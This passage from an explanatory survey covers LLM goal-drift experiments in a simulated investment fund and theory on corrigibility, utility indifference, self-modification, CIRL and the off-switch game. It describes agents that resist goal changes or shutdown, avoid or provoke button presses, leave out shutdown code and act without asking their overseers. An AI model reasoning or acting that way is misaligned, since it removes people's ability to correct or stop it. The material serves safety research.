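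When pressured by email to give up profit, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted. Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, even though they had resisted the emails. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal over the next ten quarters.

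### Noticing a new goal and acting on it

Both groups also tested whether models would switch from one goal to another. Arike and colleagues told the models to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then immediately start minimising emissions and sell their high-emission stocks. Nobody told the models when the fund had reached that value, so they had to keep checking it. Menon and colleagues reversed the order, telling their models to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter and then maximise profit.

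A model can fail this test because it doesn't notice that the goal has changed, or because it notices and doesn't follow through. Suppose it invests one unit of money a quarter for 32 quarters under the old goal and for ten under the new one, and prices stay constant. Arike and colleagues also score drift through inaction, which is the share of the final portfolio still in the old goal's stocks, compared with a run that never had the old goal. The possible results are:

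| Behaviour after the change | Drift through action | Drift through inaction | Menon and colleagues' score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps buying the old kind of stock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buys the new kind but sells nothing | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Buys the new kind and sells the old | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single score of 0.76 could come from a model that buys the wrong stocks or from one that only keeps them, but the pair of scores distinguishes the two.

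When the goal switched from profit to emissions, agents consistently drifted more through inaction than through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its old stocks it kept. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, including some that began with 64 quarters of pursuing profit, and it rarely failed to sell its old ones.

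The transcripts of the switch from emissions to profit show both kinds of failure. Two quarters after the switch, which followed a 32-quarter first phase, GPT-4o mini was still choosing stocks for their low emissions. Qwen3-235B wrote that profit was now its only objective and called two poor performers "prime candidates for sale", but it kept them because it had no explicit order to sell, and invested only its new money for profit. Menon and colleagues found that the newer models consistently recognised the new goal. Most had little drift afterwards, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not fully follow the new goal. When the models instead took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after the change, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift of 0 within ten more quarters.

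Ambiguous instructions explain part of the failure to act. Menon and colleagues' prompt stated that existing investments counted as part of the budget. In runs inherited from GPT-4o mini under pressure, GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently when the prompt included that sentence, but imperfectly when it didn't. The sentence made less difference to the other models.

Arike and colleagues tested whether the length of the conversation caused the drift. When they replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They infer that models copy the pattern of their past behaviour, which is consistent with the most likely explanation for the model that kept raising its consumption in steps of 5. But a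 model that copies random strings fails at the task without pursuing the old goal, and most correlations with ordinary drift were not statistically significant.

The type of task also matters. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the model orders a hospital queue, putting insured patients first while messages urge it to treat the sickest first. Drift might be the better behaviour here. Models that took over from GPT-4o mini recovered more easily in this simulation than in the stock-trading task. The researchers suggest this is because the task is simpler. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, so there is less of the previous model's work to undo.

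In another test, the researchers let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions without mentioning the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, while the standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did switch when it could reason at length first, but in one run it did not recognize that its goal had changed. It concluded that it had been "doing the complete opposite of my mandate", although it had followed its earlier instructions correctly.

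An agent that accepts new goals also needs a rule for which messages can set them. When Menon and colleagues set profit as the goal in the system prompt and had the user ask for low emissions immediately afterwards, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept pursuing profit in every run. The Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did what the user asked. The researchers count switching to the user's goal as a failure to follow the system prompt, but in many jobs the user is entitled to change the task. An assistant that ignores emails arguing for another goal but accepts a direct instruction to adopt it may be behaving as its designers intended.

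## Agents that can influence their own objectives

A robot that accepts new goals from its owner may also be able to block them, invite them or write its own. Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. His example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot that only wants to win chess games.

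Suppose the robot wins ten games of chess a day, and its owner wants to change its utility function so that it plays checkers too, which would leave time for only five wins at chess. After the change, the robot would value five wins at each game as much as it now values ten at chess. But it evaluates the change beforehand, with a utility function that gives checkers no value, so it counts the change only as a loss of five wins a day and resists. The argument also applies to goals other than chess, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists goal preservation among the candidates for "convergent" goals, which are useful for achieving a very wide range of other goals.

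The argument needs several premises:

- The agent can predict how a new goal would change its later choices.
- It judges the resulting future by the utility function it has now.
- That function gives weight to what happens after the change.
- Nothing that comes with the change makes up for the loss.

Omohundro argued that agents will tend to preserve their utility functions, but he also described exceptions. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on his paper, imagines an agent whose utility is the total time for which the utility function stored inside it has the value zero, so its best plan is to overwrite that function with one that is always zero. A less contrived agent might want its future preferences to be satisfied, whatever they are, which would give it a reason to acquire preferences that are easy to satisfy. An agent with little memory might also delete parts of its utility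 function that it never expects to use.

Changing a goal can also deter an attack. Say a rival could take 5 of an agent's 10 units, and retaliating would use up 1 more. An agent that cares only about its units won't retaliate, so the rival can attack safely. If the agent gives itself a real desire for revenge and lets the rival see it, the rival may stay away, and the agent keeps all 10. A threat can also give an agent a reason to change its goal. If the owner is 60 per cent likely to switch the chess robot off for good when it refuses checkers, the robot expects 4 wins a day from refusing and 5 from accepting, so it accepts.

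Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take the means to the goals it currently has, not to keep those goals. A robot that has abandoned chess no longer has the goal of winning, so it isn't failing to take the means to any of its goals.

This argument refutes the claim that merely having a goal commits an agent to keeping it. Someone who wants to finish a crossword needn't mind losing interest in it. But the argument doesn't apply to a chess robot that maximises expected wins over its whole future, because the robot still ranks futures by wins when it chooses whether to abandon chess. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real AI systems will have goals that concern what happens even after the systems abandon them.

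Agents that can influence their own objectives may also have many goals. Thorstad argues, in the case of resistance to shutdown, that predicting what an agent with many final goals will do requires knowing how it balances them. The same applies here. If the robot also values doing what its owner asks, and values it more than five wins a day, it will learn checkers.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

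Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and discovers that a certain command will replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

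Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that its later self will choose by the new one.

Suppose an agent receives 0.6 per step while it plays good chess and 0.1 per step once it no longer cares about chess, with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. The agent can make a good move and change its utility function in the same step.

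| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the easy goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.2 | 2.0 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 1.2 | 1.2 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 1.2 | 0.7 | Keeps its goal |

If the agent changes its goal, it still gets a chess value of 0.7: 0.6 for the present move and 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.1 for all later ones. The change therefore loses it 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The hedonistic agent ignores this loss because after the change it will score every step as 1. At worst, according to Everitt and colleagues, its only aims would then be to survive and to stop anyone from restoring its old goal. The ignorant agent has no reason to make or avoid the change, so it may wreck itself by accident.

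*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition. A realistic agent may break ties however it likes, but any policy it adopts will still be optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. It can therefore rewrite itself to run faster, and its designers needn't add a penalty for self-modification. Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they define the agent as maximising exactly what they use to measure performance. The two failures are more informative, because a designer who doesn't think about self-modification could easily build a hedonistic or an ignorant agent.

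The theorem's guarantee covers the utility function but not the information that goes into it, so a realistic chess agent might still hack the chess program to make it report wins. The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify its utility function.

Realism also has drawbacks. The agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its original utility function, and if they meant it to learn its utility function gradually, it will prefer to stop learning.

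### Compensating an agent for a new goal

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Arbital's *Utility indifference* states three conditions for a switch that changes an agent's goal: the agent should want to keep the switch working, and should not want to prevent anyone from pressing it or to cause anyone to press it.

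Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed to meet the last two conditions by compensation. Suppose an agent expects 10 if its goal stands and 4 if someone replaces it. Like the agent with the off switch, it has a reason to interfere. Now add 6 to its utility whenever the replacement happens. If p is the probability of replacement, the agent expects

(1 − p) × 10 + p × (4 + 6) = 10

whatever p is, so it gains nothing by raising or lowering p.

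A fixed payment of 6 works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If it wins a lottery and now expects 15 from its present goal, replacement is worth only 10 and it should prevent it. If its prospects fall to 7, it should provoke the replacement. Soares and colleagues therefore let the compensation depend on the agent's action a:

f(a) = E[U_N | button not pressed, a] − E[U_S | button pressed, a]

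*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) models an agent with a shutdown button. The agent follows its normal utility function, U_N, unless someone presses the button, which switches it to U_S, a utility function that rewards shutting down. A correction term makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not the button is pressed. The paper proves that this agent obeys the button and won't give up any expected utility, however small the amount, to change the chance of a press.

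Unfortunately, it won't pay any cost to keep the button effective either. Soares and colleagues imagine the agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines stop when someone presses the button, or save a little time by leaving this out. With some made-up numbers:

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 10 | 10.1 |
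| U_S if someone presses | 4 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 6 | 1,010.1 |
| Total, pressed or not | 10 | 10.1 |

The compensation subtracts U_S, the shutdown utility, so the worse the consequences of a press are by that measure, the more compensation the agent receives. The two effects cancel, so the agent gains nothing by maintaining the shutdown machinery and saves the time that maintenance would take. This defect is hard to repair within the method, because the same cancellation makes the agent indifferent to the button.

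The agent may also arrange for the button to be pressed when it gets bad news. Suppose a fair coin toss will give it a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the compensation raises the value of a press to 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin toss. An agent that couldn't reach the button might instead commit to doing something destructive after tails, so that its programmers would press the button.

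Small errors in the compensation cause other problems. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent the value it would expect once it has reached the state in which someone can press the button. In that state, the agent is indifferent to the button being pressed, but it may still avoid reaching the state or turn itself into an agent without a button. Armstrong warned that an agent able to redesign itself might keep the compensation but undermine its purpose, for example by making defection more valuable in situations that the compensation doesn't cover.

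*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tested a similar correction in a toy universe where the agent could lobby people to hasten or delay pressing the button. The correction stopped the lobbying, but keeping the agent corrigible in more complicated universes required additional measures.

*Human Control* (2023) describes a better repair, causal indifference. The agent evaluates each action by imagining that something outside its control sets the button, instead of treating an unpressed button as evidence about the coin. In a simple version, it gives equal weight to the button being pressed and not pressed. Obedient machinery is then worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and disobedient machinery about −495, so the agent makes the machines obey. The arm no longer helps, because the coin is still worth only 5 when the button is held unpressed. Thornley's Neutrality+ condition similarly ignores probabilities,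 although it starts from preferential gaps. But causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. The agent won't manipulate its owner into leaving the button alone, but it needn't tell her about a fault that would make her want to press it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from an agent that can reject any update to its goal without penalty. The new reward for an action is its value under the original goal if the agent rejected the update, plus a small bonus δ if the agent accepts. Suppose that carrying on with its work is worth 10 to the agent, while taking a detour to disable the update channel is worth 9. With the new reward, the agent gets 10 + δ by carrying on and accepting, so it has no reason to take the detour. Because this reward already includes long-run value, the agent maximises only its next reward and has no incentive to arrange more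 updates to collect later bonuses.

This removes the agent's motive to sacrifice anything to resist, and it avoids rewarding the agent more when the new goal goes badly. On its own, however, the formula doesn't give the agent a reason to include the code that makes the machines obey. The agent could accept an update with or without that code, so it would compare 10 + δ with 10.1 + δ and again leave the code out.

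### Dynamic-reward MDPs

Influence over objectives can also be gradual, and the objectives may belong to someone else. A video service tries to satisfy its users' tastes, but what they watch changes those tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a dynamic-reward MDP. It has states, actions and a set of "cognitive states" θ, each with its own reward function R_θ. The transition probabilities

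T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

describe how an action changes both the world and the person. θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.

Treating θ as part of an ordinary state, as with the mouse's thirst, doesn't determine which standard for scoring histories is right. The obvious reward scores each step by the tastes the person has at that step, but R_θ can also score a step by tastes the person has lost or not yet acquired. Carroll and colleagues proved that every standard for scoring whole histories can be the reward of an ordinary MDP if the state includes the history.

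Their main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Ordinary Bob scores the conspiracies at −100 and doing nothing at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the recommender then does nothing for a step, he reverts. Over three steps, starting with ordinary Bob, the two constant policies score as follows:

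| Whose tastes count | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Current: Bob's at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Final: Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Uninfluenced: those Bob would have had if left alone | 30 | −300 |

The current standard permits the manipulation because two steps at 100 outweigh the first step at −100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use this standard, since each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. The final standard is worse because it ignores Bob's original objection and would favour the conspiracies even over a single step, by 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues compare the final standard to training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward a model for flattering or misleading the raters.

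Both of the other standards protect Bob here, but they differ if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist. Under the initial standard, the agent then shows him conspiracies forever, and would draw him back if he lost interest. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent similarly defends whatever goal it started with. The uninfluenced standard is based on what Bob would want if left alone, and he would revert. Under it, the agent shows him one conspiracy, which he wants, and then stops, for a score of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

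Neither standard rules out harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being a poet and score that life at −10 per step. Without the assistant's influence he would keep the ambition, so under both standards the assistant should motivate him.

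The initial and uninfluenced standards can also forbid changes that seem good. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she is glad of them once she has started exercising. Carroll and colleagues model her case with exactly the same numbers as Bob's. The trainer nudges her under the current and final standards but not under the initial and uninfluenced ones. So no rule that uses only those numbers can both protect Bob and help Diana.

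One reply is that the model omits something important, such as whether the videos mislead Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could put every morally relevant fact into the reward functions. They seem right about general-purpose assistants, though designers of a service with a narrow job may be able to list the kinds of influence that are off limits.

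### Allowing only some influence

A stricter rule would maximise current satisfaction without changing how the person's tastes would otherwise have developed, but it would also forbid harmless changes. Suppose a music service plays pop by default, and a listener scores pop and jazz at 5 each but would score jazz at 8 after hearing some. The rule forbids playing him jazz only because he would come to like it more.

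Carroll and colleagues propose a more permissive standard, ParetoUD. A policy must be at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person could come to have, and it must be Pareto-optimal among the policies that do so. Three jazz tracks pass because they tie with three pop tracks at 15 under the listener's old tastes and score 24 to pop's 15 under his new ones. If he had initially scored jazz at 4, the jazz tracks would fail, with 12 to pop's 15 under his old tastes. For Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes. This is a reasonable safeguard against conspiracy theories, but it also prevents a personal trainer from nudging anyone, which leaves the trainer with little use.

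Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. With only two steps, a recommender that uses Bob's current tastes would leave him alone, because showing him conspiracies would score −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing would score 20. But clickbait brings immediate reward and loses the user's trust later, so a system that considers only the next step will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues also proved that, in simple cases with one irreversible change of tastes, a system that maximises current satisfaction will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the average reward it can obtain in the long run.

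A defender of the current standard could answer that if Bob's numbers are right, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is best for him. This answer requires his scores before and after the change to be comparable, which was also a difficulty for averaging a person's successive selves. It also requires both versions of Bob to report honestly. If they don't, ordinary Bob could block the conspiracies by scoring them at −300, which would lower their total to −100. Conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his score to 200, which would return the total to 100, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

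*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how much a system influences a person's preferences instead of deciding whose tastes count. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference over time and how fast preferences may shift. Suppose a listener's interest in jazz, on a scale from 0 to 1, would stay at 0.2 under the baseline, but the system raises it to 0.3 and then 0.4. The differences from the baseline, 0.1 and 0.2, add up to 0.3. A limit of 0.3 on the total would allow this but no further difference.

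Such bounds allow harmless changes that a complete ban would prevent, and they could stop a system from transforming someone overnight. But they limit only how far and how fast preferences move, and Bob's would move as far as Diana's. They also depend on the baseline, which *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges will vary with a person's culture and stage of development. If the baseline is a service that already shows Bob conspiracy theories every day, a new service could do the same and have no measured influence on him.

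## Uncertainty about the objective

An agent may have a fixed aim without knowing which utility function describes it. One can model such an agent as holding probabilities over candidate utility functions. For example, suppose a robot's only aim is to do what is best for its owner, and it could repaint her kitchen while she is out. With probability 0.6 she will like the new colour, which would be worth +10 to her, and with probability 0.4 she will hate it, which would be worth −10. The robot then has two candidate utility functions, one for each case.

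If the robot has to decide before she returns, its uncertainty makes no difference. Painting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 and leaving the kitchen alone is worth 0, so it paints. A robot that was certain that painting was worth exactly 2 would do the same. More generally, if the candidates u₁ and u₂ have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected value of an option A is

p₁E[u₁(A)] + p₂E[u₂(A)] = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)(A)]

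The agent therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain its objective is the weighted average, with the probabilities as Harsanyi's weights. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), an agent in an MDP can also replace a distribution over reward functions with its mean, provided it can't learn more about the reward.

If the robot can phone her first, it will paint only when she wants it to. The plan is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, of which the call adds 4. A robot that was certain of the average would assign no value to calling. Uncertainty about the objective thus affects behaviour only when the agent can learn something that might change its choice. For the same reason, a taste of sucrose was worth something only to a rat that was unsure of the sucrose's value.

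### Keeping options open

Learning is useful only if the agent still has a choice when the information arrives. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and a single option from that set later. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain the idea with a menu for a dinner several months away. Someone who knows that she will want fish finds a menu of fish and steak exactly as good as a menu of fish alone. If she prefers the longer menu both to fish alone and to steak alone, she behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes. Kreps proved that under mild conditions one can write the value of a menu to such a person as

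V(menu) = Σₛ max_b U(b, s)

where s runs over the tastes she might have and b over the dishes on the menu. Suppose she will want either fish (fish 1, steak 0) or steak (fish 0, steak 1). Each dish alone is worth 1 and the menu with both is worth 2. If she had to name her dish today, even the longer menu would be worth only 1, because she would have to pick one dish for both tastes. That is the weighted average again.

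Her choices between menus don't reveal which tastes she has in mind, though. Dekel and colleagues give the example of someone who cares only about how many of three dishes are on the menu. Two quite different sets of tastes explain her choices:

| Dish | First set of tastes | Second set of tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the first set of tastes and 3, 5 and 6 with the second, so both sets rank the menus the same way. Dekel and colleagues distinguished such sets by putting lotteries on the menu. A menu with dish 1 and an even lottery between dishes 2 and 3 is worth 5 with the first set and 4.5 with the second. Adding an even lottery between dishes 1 and 2 leaves the first value unchanged but raises the second to 5. Dekel and colleagues proved that lotteries make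 the set of possible tastes essentially unique, as long as each taste satisfies the expected-utility axioms.

They also dropped Kreps's assumption that a longer menu is never worse. The man who stays out of the bar because the wine would tempt him prefers a shorter menu. Choices between menus can therefore help distinguish uncertainty about one's tastes from an expected conflict with them, although someone might also prefer a short menu because a long one is tiring to read.

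*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a "delayed specification" game in which an AI assistant can learn nothing about the true reward until some time t, after which it knows the reward. Until t, the assistant has a reason to avoid irreversible steps, and by the same reasoning it may have a reason to stay switched on.

### Learning the goal from a person

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. If a robot simply adopted the reward it inferred, then watching people make coffee would make it want coffee. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by modelling a game (CIRL, for short) between a human and a robot:

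- Both players see the state of the world and each other's actions.
- Both receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, their two actions and a parameter θ.
- Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability distribution over it.

Because the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without these being added as separate goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on θ, the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ.

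In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this infers that θ is below 0.5, acts on the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

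Acting like an expert is therefore not always the best way to teach. In the best equilibrium, the human makes one of each item whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot has to expect this because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises, what an action reveals in these games depends on what she would have done with other goals. If she is thinking only of her own turn, making one of each means that θ is exactly 0.5, but if she is teaching, it means only that θ is near 0.5.

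Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same advantage for instructive demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while an instructive one also visited other good areas. Robots that learned from the instructive demonstrations chose significantly better routes than those that learned from the expert ones.

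Solving these games used to be practical only for small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume a perfectly rational human. *AssistanceZero* (2025) showed that complex versions are tractable too, but its method needs a model of how people respond to the AI's actions. This model plays the same role as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, so behaviour alone can't confirm that it is right.

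### The off-switch game

The off-switch game applies this idea to shutdown. A robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. In the kitchen example, acting is worth 2, switching off is worth 0, and deferring to an owner who always decides correctly is worth 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never loses by deferring to such a person, and that it strictly gains if the action might be good and might be bad. Its gain over the next best choice is the smaller of two amounts:

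min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]} = min{6, 4} = 4

Here 6 is what the robot gains over switching itself off, and 4 is the expected loss it avoids by not acting alone. Under utility indifference, it makes no difference to the agent whether the button is pressed, but this robot benefits from a working switch because its owner's decision carries information. If the switch were instead pressed at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act.

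People also make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only when e is below 0.4. If the stakes stay equal but the robot believes it will succeed with probability p, where p is above ½, it defers only when e is less than 1 − p, its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time, and a robot that is completely certain will overrule anyone who might err. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

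A designer could keep a robot deferential by making it less sure about its objective than its evidence warrants, for instance by having it discount what people tell it. But the robot then makes worse choices, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In one set of simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

### Errors in the robot's beliefs

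The case for deference assumes that the owner's true preferences are among those the robot considers possible. If the robot assigns zero probability to the owner hating the colour, painting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e), so any chance e of the owner wrongly refusing is enough for the robot to go ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour.

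In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey works through an example with a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one robot out of ten, a sign error changes the formula to 2 + 52θ, which makes the risky action appear to be worth 2 or 54. This robot ignores an order to shut down because it expects to do better by continuing whatever θ is, so no evidence about θ can correct it. The resulting disasters happen 5 per cent of the time, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than people can gain from the robots in all the other cases.

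If the programmers hard-code obedience to shutdown orders, people can ask every robot for the safe action and shut down any that disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the states in which the button works if it can. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system that has no reason to remove it and a small reason to keep it. This division of labour is sensible because the module is most useful when the robot's beliefs are wrong.

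### When the robot has learned all it can

Another objection is that the robot may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Suppose it has narrowed its goal to two equally likely utility functions. If it acts on their average now, it achieves a utility of 4 whichever is correct. If it shuts down, its owner, who knows the correct one, achieves 6 without it, so it prefers shutting down to acting now. But it may be able to avoid shutdown, study her until it knows which function is correct, and then achieve 10. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a capable agent would choose this last plan. Once it had learned all it could, it would treat the average of any remaining candidates as a fixed goal.

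Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the goal. If the kitchen robot could instead work out the answer from its owner's old photographs, with an error rate f, acting without asking would be worth 6 − 10f, and it would do so whenever f was less than e.

Convincing the robot that it can't learn about the goal from people's behaviour doesn't help, because it would then learn nothing from their decision to press the button and have no reason to respect it.

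One reply is that the owner shouldn't mind. If the robot learns the correct function, she gets 10 by letting it continue and only 6 by stopping it. She loses out when the robot settles on the wrong function, which happens because of its initial probabilities. Arbital accepts that with the right starting point, designers could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. The objection is therefore largely the misspecification problem arising later. It still matters because people want an off switch mainly in case they got the starting point wrong, which is when uncertainty offers the least protection. Uncertainty offers more protection while the robot still has much to learn and people are its best source of information.

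### Private information and misleading answers

Deference can also fail when nobody has made a mistake. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the human and the AI different information. An AI has some code for deleting files, which suits either old or new computers. Only the AI knows which kind of code it is, and only the human knows which version of the operating system she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

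| Human's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best choice is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The best plan is for the AI to run old code without asking and ask about new code, which averages (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The human can then also infer from the AI's question that the code is new.

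Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer to the human if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant where the version number is 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the AI always defers if the human can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to defer on only one of the two types of code.

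One remedy is for the AI to report what it knows. In the original example, a full report would let the human run exactly the right code, for an average payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always defer. But if the AI can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can make it defer less. This does no harm in these games because the AI shares the human's payoff. In practice, people would have trouble distinguishing this helpful AI from one that bypassed them for worse reasons.

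Even without private information, misunderstandings can give an assistant reason to act before asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if she always answers correctly. If a fraction ε of her answers are wrong, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Alice might mislead Rob by lying or by deceiving herself, or a bad connection might distort her answer.

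This result is compatible with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information received before a decision never lowers an agent's expected utility. The theorem covers an agent that listens to Alice and then chooses for itself, whereas an agent that defers does what she says. With ε at 2 per cent, Rob would choose to book regardless of what Alice said, so listening is worth 40 and obeying only 39.7.

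The threshold depends on which mistakes Alice makes. Neth treats her errors as equally likely whether the hotel would delight her or make almost no difference to her. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' models, a person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so she errs mostly when little is at stake. With β = 1, Alice would be wrong about 1.4 per cent of the time, which is above Neth's threshold, yet asking her would still be worth 40.48. Wrong answers caused by lies or bad phone lines need not follow this pattern.

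Neth also doubts that AI agents will always value learning. Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent can have good reason to refuse free information if it thinks it might update badly or if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Neth argues that Rob's belief that Alice probably misspoke justifies going ahead only if his initial probabilities are reasonable. He adds that specifying those probabilities may be as hard as specifying the goal, which is the problem uncertainty was supposed to avoid. He is right that uncertainty can't guarantee deference, but it still gives an agent a reason to ask, which an agent with a fixed goal lacks. That reason is strongest when the agent is unsure and the person is reliable. Irreversible actions,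 such as a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange, also seem to need a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's probabilities.

### Goals with no common scale

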